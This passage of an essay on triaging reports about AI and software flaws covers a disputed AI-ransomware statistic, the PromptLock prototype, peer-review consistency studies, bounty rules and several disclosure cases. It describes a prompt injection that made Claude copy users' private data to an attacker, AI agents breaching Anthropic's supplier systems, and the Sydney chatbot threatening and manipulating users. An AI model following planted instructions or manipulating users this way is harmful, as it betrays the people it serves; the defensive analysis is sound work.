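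The body of the paper makes a weaker claim. It counts 2,811 ransomware attacks and attributes 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups that use AI. Those 2,272 are all the attacks by eight groups, including 815 by LockBit. If a group had used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, this method would count every attack it made as AI-driven. The paper doesn't explain how its authors decided which groups used AI.

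The total also appears to cover only ten gangs. A later table lists ten "AI associated" groups, the same eight plus Play and Medusa. Their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811, which the paper gives as the number of all recorded ransomware attacks. The 80.83% would then be the share of the ten gangs' attacks that eight of them carried out. It leaves out every other ransomware gang, so it can't be a share of all ransomware, even if the eight groups used AI in every attack.

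The citations beside the groups' names are also weak. For four of the eight groups, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks (75%), the paper cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, notes that none of these advisories mention AI. For a fifth group, Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the attacks it counts happened before then. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both spread in 2017 without any AI.

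News coverage made the claim sound even stronger. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* presented the share of attacks by groups said to use AI as the share of ransomware powered by AI. Security researchers did not widely criticize the figure until late October. Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and MIT had taken it offline by 31 October. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* describes this as a forced withdrawal. An editor's note on MIT's article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, says the working paper "is being updated following recent reviews".

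Some ransomware groups probably did use AI in 2024. For one of the eight, FunkSec, the report cites research by the security company Check Point on the group's use of AI. But FunkSec accounts for only 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6%. If a safety team received a report like this, the useful reply would be to ask what evidence the authors had for each group, because rejecting the whole subject as hype would lose the part that was true.

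### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware". The program used a freely available language model to write its malicious code while it ran. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file to see whether antivirus programs recognise it.

The samples came from New York University. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the program as a research prototype built to study whether a language model could run a ransomware attack without human help. Raz told CyberScoop that his team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*). iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the team hadn't clearly marked the program as academic work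 and that it did not function outside the laboratory.

ESET was more careful than people often suggest when they say it mistook a student project for a criminal attack. Its press release called PromptLock a proof of concept, and *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), on ESET's research site, said nobody had seen it in actual attacks. The exaggeration came mostly from how people understood the announcement. CyberScoop wrote that ESET had claimed to find the ransomware "in the wild", a phrase security researchers normally use for malware that criminals are using against real victims. Raz thought this presentation was why the coverage was so widespread.

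A reader who wanted to know whether criminals were using PromptLock could have asked ESET to identify a single victim. The program's instructions also included a Bitcoin address that a criminal seeking a ransom would be unlikely to use, since it was reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous creator.

After the researchers contacted ESET, the company updated its post on 3 September but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible, because such a program can exist without anyone having used it to attack a victim. A safety team should log the program's existence and its use in an attack as separate claims, since a prototype justifies work on defences, while an attack in progress may justify waking people up at night.

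The prototype was also an early sign of a real problem. Google's analysts later observed AI-powered malware in real use, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. A team that had marked the whole topic as a false alarm in September might have been slow to believe Google's report.

### The cheapest check in each case

| Case | Origin | Cheapest check | What the check would have found |
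|---|---|---|---|
| Sokal's article | Hoax | Ask one physicist to read it | Errors that a physics student would notice |
| "Rooter", by SCIgen | Hoax | Ask one computer scientist to read a page | Sentences that have nothing to do with each other |
| The dog park paper | Hoax | Look up the author's institute | No such institute |
| Allan Brooks's encryption claim | Sincere error | Ask for the secret factors of a large number | No answer, or factors that give the wrong number |
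| The 80% ransomware figure | Exaggeration | Add up the attacks in the paper's tables | A total that covers only ten gangs |
| PromptLock as an active threat | Exaggeration | Ask for one victim | None known |

None of these checks would have taken more than a few hours, and some would have taken minutes. But it is easy to choose the right check once you know the answer. If Sokal's editors had verified his identity, they would have learned only that he was a real physicist. A team that runs every check in the table on every report will spend far more time than the table suggests, and some checks will count against true reports. For example, a researcher who reports a real flaw under a pseudonym would fail the identity check that exposed Helen Wilson.

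The table also can't show how common each kind of false claim is. Three of the six cases are hoaxes, but hoaxes make good stories, and hoaxers usually want people to find out. Someone who sincerely reports a mistaken finding and then quietly drops it gets no news coverage. Six false claims also can't provide a likelihood ratio for any of the checks.

Finding out how common something is requires a systematic search. In 2021, Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé used software to search the scientific literature for SCIgen's stock phrases. They found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, and estimated that there were about 75 per million computing papers. Someone who knew only the famous cases might have guessed a much higher rate. Publishers had retracted or removed only 46 of the 243, so most had never caused a scandal.

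That search worked because SCIgen reuses a fixed set of templates. Modern language models don't use templates, so a safety team can't count its own hoaxes and delusions by searching for phrases. It would have to take a random sample of the reports it has checked and found false, and record the likely origin of each. Many would probably be marked "unknown", since a fabricated log looks the same whether the reporter or a chatbot invented it.

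## What quick rejection misses

Safety teams rarely learn which of the reports they closed were true, because hardly anyone looks at a closed ticket again. There is better evidence about papers that academic journals reject, because authors usually publish them elsewhere and anyone can later count their citations.

### What editors turn away

A triager who closes a report without testing it acts much like a journal editor who desk-rejects a manuscript, refusing it without asking outside reviewers. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* describes how the author gets a message that the paper is not fit for the journal, sometimes without a reason. According to Nikolić (2026), in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a single editor makes the decision quickly, often from the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest.

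To see how such decisions turned out, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*) in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015). The manuscripts were submitted in 2003 and 2004, according to a passage quoted in Bloom's *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014), so the papers had about a decade to collect citations. Editors rejected more than 70% of the 1,008 without sending them for peer review. The journals accepted 62 in all, and 757 of the 946 they rejected later appeared elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *journal rejection doesnt imply lack of article importance*.

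On average, the editors judged well. The 62 papers they accepted were later cited more than the 757 they rejected that were published elsewhere. Among the rejected papers, those sent to outside reviewers were cited more than those the editors rejected on their own. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without outside review.

Fourteen papers are too few to show that editors are especially bad at recognising the best work. The journals accepted about 6% of submissions, so a lottery with the same acceptance rate would have missed all 14 about 41% of the time. But there is no sign that the editors did better than the lottery at picking the very top papers. The comparison also slightly favours the editors, because a paper in *The Lancet* finds more readers, which should have helped the accepted papers into the top 14.

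Some of the refusals may have been correct. Fiona Godlee, then editor of *The BMJ*, replied that an excellent biotechnology paper might fall outside a clinical journal's focus. Bug bounty programs close some true reports as out of scope for the same reason. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because they reflect attention, and many of the most cited papers in science describe routine methods.

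A later study of many journals, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, is more favorable to editors. It compared the manuscripts each journal had refused with the median paper in the journals that eventually published them. For 93% of the journals, the refused manuscripts were cited less than that median paper, and on average they received only about 40% as many citations. Editors at more highly cited journals tended to judge better.

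The two results are compatible because an editor can be good at telling solid papers from weak ones without being able to predict which will be exceptional. The later study averages over all the manuscripts a journal refused, while the 14 manuscripts in Siler, Lee and Bero's study were the top 2% of a large group.

A screen's record on ordinary reports may therefore not predict how it handles extraordinary ones. The overall pass rate won't reveal the problem, because serious flaws are too rare to affect it much. At curl, for example, only three of the first 73 confirmed vulnerabilities were rated high severity. A screen that passed 68 of the other 70 but only one of those three would still have passed 95% of true reports. A safety team needs to count serious reports separately, even if it takes years to collect enough of them.

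### Two committees, one paper

Citations take years to accumulate, so a faster way to examine a screening process is to run it twice on the same material and count how often the answers differ. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence did this when they oversaw paper selection for the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave about 10% of the submissions to two independent committees and describe the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

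| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Chance that the other committee refused an accepted paper | About 50% | 50.6% |
| Chance that the other committee accepted a refused paper | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The last row shows that about one rejected paper in seven would have been accepted if different people had reviewed it. For triage, this matters more than the finding people mostly discussed from the 2014 result, that half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its reviews.

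Many of the papers were borderline, so this doesn't mean that one refusal in seven was a mistake. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as borderline, the 2021 figure fell from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two committees reached opposite decisions. A triager can therefore be wrong even when two nearby colleagues give the same answer.

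The committees disagreed most about which papers to single out. One committee picked 29 of the 882 for a talk or a special mention, the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics specialists, which is the part of the process most like escalating a vulnerability report. The committees flagged 23 and 22 papers, and again only three were the same. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. A safety team that tells its triagers to escalate "anything serious" should expect similar disagreement. The list of flaw types suggested earlier, with a *V* for each, would at least give everyone the same definition.

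To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence also fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 review scores. They estimated that, after correcting for reviewers who are generally harsh or generous, about half of the variation reflected opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to later citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak, at 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper ended up with more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. This fits what happened at the medical journals.

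Making triagers more consistent would not necessarily improve their decisions. Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake, since two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly and choose badly. They argue that if a process is going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that one type of paper doesn't lose out every time. For instance, a fixed rule against undefined terms would close a newcomer's report however often he sent it, while a different triager might have given it a chance.

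When two committees reviewed the same paper, NeurIPS accepted it if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. A safety team could copy this by closing a report only when two people independently want to close it. In 2021, each committee accepted about 200 of the 882 papers, and at least one accepted 302, so a team whose reviewers disagreed as often would send about 50% more reports to a full check. The extra work makes sense for types of flaw with a very high *V*, but probably not for the whole queue.

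### Where the comparison with journals fails

An author whose paper is desk-rejected loses some time and pride but can usually publish it elsewhere, as happened with four out of five of the manuscripts the medical journals refused. Someone who finds a flaw in a company's model can't take it to a competitor, because usually only that company can fix it. If the company closes the report, the reporter can argue, publish the finding, sell it or give up. Meanwhile the flaw stays open, and most of the people at risk don't know that anyone reported it.

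In another respect, safety teams are better off than reviewers of papers, because triagers who disagree about whether a prompt works can run it. Reviewers who disagree about whether a paper is important have no such test and may never settle the matter.

### Closed by category or by count

In 2025, Claude had recently become able to make network requests while running code. On 25 October, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic that text planted in a document could make Claude copy a user's private data, such as an earlier conversation, to an attacker's account. According to *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Anthropic closed the ticket an hour later, telling him that the issue was "explicitly out of scope" because it concerned model safety.

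The report was put in the wrong category, though prompt injection is hard to place under rules that separate security from model safety. The attacker uses text that the model follows, which looks like a safety problem, but the result is the theft of someone else's data. Rehberger put the distinction this way: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger attributes the closure to a "process hiccup".

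A triager could have avoided the mistake by asking who would be harmed before asking how the attack worked. Anthropic's documentation may have made this harder. In it, the company had already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and had advised users to watch for this and stop it. A triager could easily have read the report as describing a risk the company had accepted. Rehberger replied that users would assume they were safe with the default setting, which allowed connections only to a short list of approved sites.

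Testing might not have prevented the rejection either. The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused it for some time until he found a more reliable version. If he had sent the early version and a triager had tried it five times without reproducing it, Anthropic could have closed a true report.

In 2026 Apple's system blocked a report of a macOS vulnerability before a triager could see it, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Apple had limited how many reports each researcher could keep open at once, to protect its engineers from low-quality AI-generated reports, and Bynario, an Italian security startup, had reached its limit. The firm said it had used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential macOS vulnerabilities in three weeks. The blocked report concerned one in the screen-sharing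 feature that could give an attacker full control of a Mac.

The account of the flaw is Bynario's own. The limit on the number of reports applies equally to a good fifty-first report and a bad one, though a startup that sends 50 findings in three weeks does look a lot like the senders the limit was meant to stop. The flaw's estimated black-market price was $100,000 to $200,000. Buyers expect to gain more than they pay, so this price is a rough minimum for *V*. Even at $100,000, an hour's check is worthwhile if *p* is above about 1 in 670.

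### Stuck in customer support

In November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's public support forum that Sydney, a chatbot the company was testing in its search engine, Bing, had become rude. When the user threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that this was useless because nobody would listen.

That was roughly what happened for more than two months. Microsoft launched the chatbot on 7 February 2023, and within days people were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. The forum post became widely known only after the launch, when people looked for earlier signs of the behaviour.

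The post read like a customer complaint. It appeared on a support forum, where people ask for help with settings, and it neither claimed a vulnerability nor gave a reliable way to produce the behaviour. Microsoft may also have seen similar conversations in its own tests, so reading this one might not have changed the launch. Still, the post described the fault that embarrassed the company in February, and the person who wrote it had nothing to gain by reporting it.

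Apple had a clearer warning in January 2019. Grant Thompson, a 14-year-old in Arizona, was setting up a group call on FaceTime, Apple's video-calling service, when he found he could hear a friend's surroundings before the friend had answered. His mother, Michele Thompson, spent the next week trying to tell Apple by email, fax and social media. The company's security team suggested she register as a developer to file a formal bug report.

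Nine days after the discovery, other people's accounts of the bug spread online, and Apple switched off group calls that evening. It later apologised, credited the boy when it released the fix, and promised to improve how it passed such reports to the right people.

The claim was extraordinary in the sense used here. A teenager said that anyone could turn an iPhone into a listening device by calling it, and support staff must hear many stranger claims that are false. But testing it would have taken only two phones and about a minute. At $150 an hour, a minute costs $2.50, so even with a *V* of only $500,000, the test was worth running if the boy had at least a 1 in 200,000 chance of being right. Apple instead asked his mother for more paperwork, which did not help establish whether he was right. When a claim is this cheap to test, the first person to hear it should either run the test or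 know whom to call.

### Reporters with something to gain

On 13 March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli company, announced 13 flaws in AMD's processors and related chips. It had given AMD less than a day's notice, although researchers often allow 90 days. Its disclaimer said it might have a financial interest in the companies it wrote about. The same day, Viceroy Research, a firm known for betting on falling share prices, published a report arguing that AMD's shares were worth nothing. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, said the announcement looked more like stock manipulation than a security advisory.

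The flaws were real. CTS Labs had already paid Trail of Bits to examine its full technical report and demonstration code, and Dan Guido, who runs Trail of Bits, said publicly that the code worked. A week after the announcement, AMD confirmed the problems and promised updates. AMD also said that an attacker would first need administrator access, which already gives someone control of most of a computer. The flaws came nowhere near making AMD worthless, but they could still help such an attacker hide in parts of the machine that security software doesn't inspect.

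Suspicion of CTS Labs was reasonable, but a financial motive gives little reason to lower *p* for the existence of a flaw. Someone who bets against a company profits from bad news whether it is true or false, and true bad news is safer because it survives testing. The motive is a much better reason to distrust the reporter's account of the damage. Guido's statement was far stronger evidence than anything in the announcement, even though his firm had taken a fee, because he had run the code and risked his reputation by saying that it worked.

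A dispute in October 2026 between Anthropic and Cathedral, a security startup, raised the same difficulty. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and the government. Cathedral ran AI agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Cathedral says the agents got into internal systems in under 12 hours, through business software that Anthropic buys from other firms. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and internal messages about advanced models, Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

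Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. They did reach some business contact details and basic account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Anthropic closed the route, informed federal officials, and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

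So both sides agreed that the intrusion took place. They disagreed about how much it mattered and how Cathedral had behaved:

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Agents found a route in under 12 hours | Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to a supplier's |
| Detection | Cathedral disclosed the findings through the testing programme | Monitoring flagged some of the activity before the report, and staff cut off access the same day |
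| Significance | Ordinary business software can expose the country's most sensitive technology | Cathedral overstated the implications for national security |
| Conduct | Researchers kept access to data to the minimum | Cathedral did not fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything it had done |

Some of these statements are compatible. The 12 hours and the days of failure can both be accurate if Cathedral counted the 12 hours from when the agents turned to the outside software. Monitoring can also catch some of an intruder's activity and miss the rest.

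Both sides also had reasons to present the incident as they did. Cathedral had investors who valued it at $1.4 billion and contracts with three federal agencies, so an alarming result was good for business. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a less alarming one. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) reports that one unnamed official in the Trump administration, which was already in conflict with Anthropic, worried that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind.

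The best outside opinion came from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he said the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought that every company has difficulty with connections to outside software, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His opinion supports Cathedral's claim that there was a serious weakness, but not its larger claims about national security. He doesn't seem to have addressed whether Cathedral broke the rules, and the public accounts don't settle it.

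A team that receives a report like this can record separate decisions about the flaw, its severity and the reporter's conduct. If the reporter has broken the rules, the company may be right to refuse payment or exclude them from the programme, but it still has to fix the flaw, as Anthropic did.

### Re-examining a sample of closed reports

All of these cases became public because somebody published, complained again or talked to a journalist, so a team can't use them to estimate how many of its own closed reports were true. To estimate that, the team has to properly check a random sample of those reports.

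Suppose a team closed 2,000 reports last year without a full check. It draws 200 at random, checks each one, and finds that two were true. That is 1% of the sample, so the best estimate is that the team missed about 20 true reports in total, including those two.

The estimate is rough because it rests on two cases. Two true reports in a sample of 200 give a 95% range of 0.12% to 3.6% for the true rate, or roughly 2 to 70 missed among 2,000 reports. At the low end of that range, a sample of 200 would contain two or more true reports only 2.5% of the time, and at the high end it would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A sample of 400 with four true reports would narrow the range to about 5 to 50 missed.

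If a sample of 200 rejected reports contains no true ones, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 1.5% (at 95% confidence) for the share of rejected reports that are true. Out of 2,000 rejected reports, that would mean up to 30 missed.

Even a range as wide as 2 to 70 can be enough to decide what to do next, because the team only needs to know whether the rate is above the threshold *c*/*V*. If a check costs $150 and a typical missed flaw would cost $500,000, the threshold is 0.03%. The whole range is above that, so the team should check the other 1,800 reports, which would cost $270,000. If a typical missed flaw would cost $10,000, the threshold is 1.5%, which is inside the range. The team then can't tell whether the remaining reports are worth reopening, and a larger sample would help.

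Auditors should test the reports, not just reread them. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that a second reader will disagree with the first fairly often, and the disagreement won't show who was right. The auditor should not be the person who closed the report, and shouldn't see the reason for closing it until the test is finished. If the company has updated its model since the report arrived, the auditor needs the version that was running then, because a flaw that has since disappeared still counts as a miss.

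Auditors miss things too, especially when nearly everything they look at is false. The team can measure this by slipping reports it knows to be true into the sample. If the auditors catch eight out of ten, they are probably missing about a fifth of the other true reports, and the estimate of 20 should rise to 25.

It also helps to sample separately by the reason for closing. Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 reports had no steps or evidence and the team closed the other 400 as out of scope:

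| Reason for closing | Reports closed | Checked | True | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps or evidence | 1,600 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of scope | 400 | 100 | 2 | 8 |

The audit again finds two true reports among 200, but the estimate is now 8, not 20, because both came from the smaller group. The team would also know where to look first. A mistake like the one in Rehberger's case would show up in the second row. The zero in the first row doesn't rule out true reports there. By the rule of three, up to 3% of those 1,600 reports, or 48, could be true.

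None of this is possible unless triagers record why they closed each report. Nikolić complains that journals seldom record their reasons. He argues that a decision is checkable only if someone has recorded its basis, the reliability of the process can be measured, and someone other than the decision-maker can review it. His argument is one of principle, and he offers no evidence that recording reasons improves editors' decisions. In triage the benefit is more immediate, because a reason such as "the function named in step 2 does not exist in this version" gives both an auditor and the reporter something to check, while "not applicable" does not.

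An appeal route catches some wrongly rejected reports sooner than a yearly audit does, but only if the people who sent them persist. Grant Thompson's mother kept trying for a week, while many people would have stopped after the first automatic reply.

An audit of closed tickets also leaves out reports that never became tickets, such as the complaint about Sydney and the report that Apple's system blocked. To cover these, a company has to keep the text of blocked submissions and include them in the sample, along with some messages from its support channels. Whenever its own staff discover a serious flaw, someone should search the old messages for earlier descriptions of it. The search should use the words a customer would use, since the Thompson family would not have written "unauthorised microphone activation".

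## Limits on who may report and how much

A team that can't keep up with its queue can try to shorten it by ending payment for reports, pausing submissions, or limiting who may report and how often. Each of these also keeps out some true reports, and the team won't find those by auditing closed tickets.

### Ending payment

Curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026, after milder measures had failed. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg had added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Users he banned could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The bounty had paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg thought this was why reporters called every flaw critical.

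Fewer reports arrived at first, according to the *Daniel's week* letter of 12 February 2026, which also mentions some AI slop in the new inbox. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flood had mostly ended, though he suspected that the simultaneous move from HackerOne to GitHub was part of the reason. But by April reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, so ending payment didn't reduce the workload for long. Far fewer reports described invented flaws, but the reason may be better AI tools rather than the end of payment.

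Stenberg had predicted that the best reporters would keep coming without pay. Luna Tong's report of a serious flaw in September gives him some support. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the flaw led the project to bring its next release forward by a few weeks. But Tong works for Anthropic and didn't need curl's money, so her report is weak evidence about independent researchers who live on bounties. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, cite a 2025 post in which Stenberg accepted that even reducing the reward would put off some highly skilled people.

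Ending payment also deters only people who want money. Report A's writer wants a call with the chief executive, so he would have written to an unpaid inbox anyway.

### Closing the inbox

Google runs a programme that pays for reports of flaws in its open-source software, such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through it. Google attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Researchers can still try Google's other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to the same projects. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

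Curl had already closed completely for July 2026. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the team would ignore reports sent by any route until 3 August so that its members could rest. Customers with a paid support contract were exempt. If anyone else found an emergency, he wrote, "Then we get to read about it in August." The team received seven reports in its first week back, about as many as in a normal week that spring, so people evidently did not save up a month of findings and send them all at once. Some may have waited longer or given up.

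Closing the inbox saves a great deal of time and makes sense when staff need a break. But it keeps out true and false reports at the same rate, a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help sort them.

### Capping reports per person

In June 2026 Apple limited how many new reports one researcher can have open at once. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, Apple also has a 30-day cooling-off period and lets researchers ask for a higher quota, which Apple says is easy to do. Ticong (2026) writes in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* that Apple has not disclosed the size of the cap.

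Bynario, the startup whose macOS finding the cap blocked, had sent Apple only five reports in 2026 and eight the year before. Apple had fixed at least one of the eight. This record makes the firm look much less like a spammer than its claim of 50 potential flaws does. The effect of a cap on open reports also depends on how fast the company resolves them. If Apple takes three months to resolve a report, a researcher with several good ones has to wait because of Apple's backlog.

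On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv introduced a simpler cap of two papers a month for each submitter. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

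The total might have risen further without the cap, and one month is not much evidence. But a cap per person doesn't limit how many people submit. Most researchers never write more than two papers a month, and four co-authors who take turns submitting can still post eight. A similar cap on vulnerability reports would stop a startup from sending 50 findings, but it would let through most extraordinary claims, because someone who believes he has found an attack that works on every model usually has only one discovery to report.

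Apple has a separate penalty for people who repeatedly send ineligible reports, such as reports of theoretical flaws that an AI suggested and nobody tested. It may stop processing their reports for 180 days, and after more than two such pauses it may remove them from the programme permanently. During a pause, Apple will still read a report that objectively proves a flaw. A researcher can provide this proof, for example, by capturing a "Target Flag", a value that Apple plants in its systems and that the researcher can obtain only by gaining the access they claim to have.

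An AI developer could make the same exception for anyone who extracted the made-up password suggested earlier, and consider their report regardless of its other limits. The exception would not help someone like the user who found a stranger's conversation in her history, because she can't reproduce what she saw.

### Reputation scores and invitations

HackerOne gives each researcher a score, called Signal, based on how many of their past reports were valid. Programmes can require a minimum score, and GitHub set a minimum for reports made from 27 July 2026. Researchers below the threshold get up to four initial reports to build a record, which GitHub (2026) says is enough for a newcomer with a genuine finding.

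GitHub also created a permanent invitation-only tier, which researchers can enter with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Accepting seven low-severity findings in place of one critical finding favours people who report often. The tier pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 in the public programme, and promises faster replies.

Oyama and colleagues list the rules of several other programmes. They affect a newcomer with one true report very differently:

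| Programme | Rule | What the newcomer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Immunefi | One report a day until the first paid one | Report at once |
| GitHub | Up to four reports below the score threshold | Report at once |
| Cantina | A deposit for some bounties | Report after putting money in an account |
| Sherlock | No payout below a minimum number and share of valid reports | Report, probably without being paid |
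| Node.js | No reports from new researchers without a score | Nothing |

ArXiv has long used a different rule for newcomers, who may need an endorsement from an established author in the field before they can post. This lets someone with no record rely on another person's. Trail of Bits did something similar for CTS Labs when it confirmed that the AMD flaws were real. Endorsers are hard to find, though, because experts are least likely to answer a stranger with a surprising claim. Allan Brooks wrote to many experts and got one reply.

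Anthropic's model safety programme admits only approved applicants, who must keep what they find confidential. It has these limits partly because participants see sensitive biological questions and may obtain harmful answers. Others can report through the company's public form, but they don't get the free access to the protected model or the test questions that participants receive, so their reports will usually come with weaker evidence.

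### What a deposit can sort

A burden on submitting reports can separate good reports from bad ones only if it is heavier for the people who send bad ones. The economist Michael Spence described this mechanism in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see which applicants are able. Suppose education teaches nothing useful but takes less effort for able people. If the wage for graduates makes a degree worth the effort for able people but not for others, only able people will get degrees, and employers can rely on a degree as a sign of ability.

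A deposit that the reporter loses if the report is false works in a similar way. Suppose a programme pays $1,000 for a true report and asks for a $100 deposit. A careful reporter spends $300 worth of time on each report and is right 60% of the time. A careless one spends $5 worth and is right 2% of the time.

| Average per report | Careful reporter | Careless reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $600 | $20 |
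| Cost of preparing the report | $300 | $5 |
| Profit without a deposit | $300 | $15 |
| Deposit lost | $40 | $98 |
| Profit with a deposit | $260 | −$83 |

A deposit of between about $16 and $750 would deter the careless reporter but not the careful one. A $10 deposit would be too small, because the careless reporter would still make about $5 per report.

Cantina, a bounty platform, takes monetary deposits from reporters. Its *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives $100 as an example, and another version of its documentation gives $10. One stated aim is to discourage people from exaggerating severity. According to Oyama and colleagues, Cantina keeps the deposit if a report is spam or low-effort AI output but returns it after an honest mistake. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, charges a small fee on every report and never refunds it. Cantina's policy is fairer to careful reporters, but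 someone has to decide which mistakes were honest.

Stenberg has so far rejected a fee for submitting reports to curl. He points out that international payments and disputed charges would create work, and that a fee would keep out some people who had found real problems.

Deposits work badly for extraordinary claims because they sort reports by *p*, while the team cares about *pV*. Suppose an honest newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that she has found a flaw that would cost the company $500,000. Her report is worth $25,000 to the company, less the cost of checking it. But with the deposit above, her expected gain is $50 and her expected loss is $95, so she doesn't report it.

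Spence's mechanism also requires people to know which group they belong to, so a deposit deters people who know they are guessing. Brooks was wrong, but he believed he had to warn the world, and a $100 deposit would probably not have stopped him.

### Two models of bounty rules

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, modelled why researchers send so many invalid reports. In the model, a researcher divides time between searching for flaws and checking the findings. Some fixed share of the findings is real. The organisation pays a bounty for each valid report and bears a cost for processing every report, valid or not. The researcher's profit is

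bounty × number of real findings − value of time × (hours searching + hours checking)

In the model, checking findings takes researchers' time and earns them nothing extra. A researcher who submits everything unchecked is still paid for each real finding, while the organisation has to deal with the rest. The model therefore predicts that, without a rule against invalid reports, no researcher will spend time checking.

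Laszka and colleagues compare three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only researchers whose reports are valid often enough, as HackerOne's score does. A rate threshold limits how many reports each person can send in a given period. The third, which they propose, rewards researchers for accuracy and lets each researcher decide how much checking is worthwhile.

Under an accuracy threshold, researchers do just enough checking to qualify. If a share *f* of their findings is real and the threshold is *t*, the share they have to check is

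(*t* − *f*) / (*t* × (1 − *f*))

At curl's usual rate of 15% real findings, researchers would have to check 82% of their findings to meet a threshold of 50% real reports. Out of 100 findings, 15 are real and 85 are not. Checking 82 of them weeds out about 70 false ones, which leaves 15 true reports and 15 false ones. But the threshold also reduces the number of true reports, because each new finding now brings extra checking, so researchers spend less time searching and some stop altogether.

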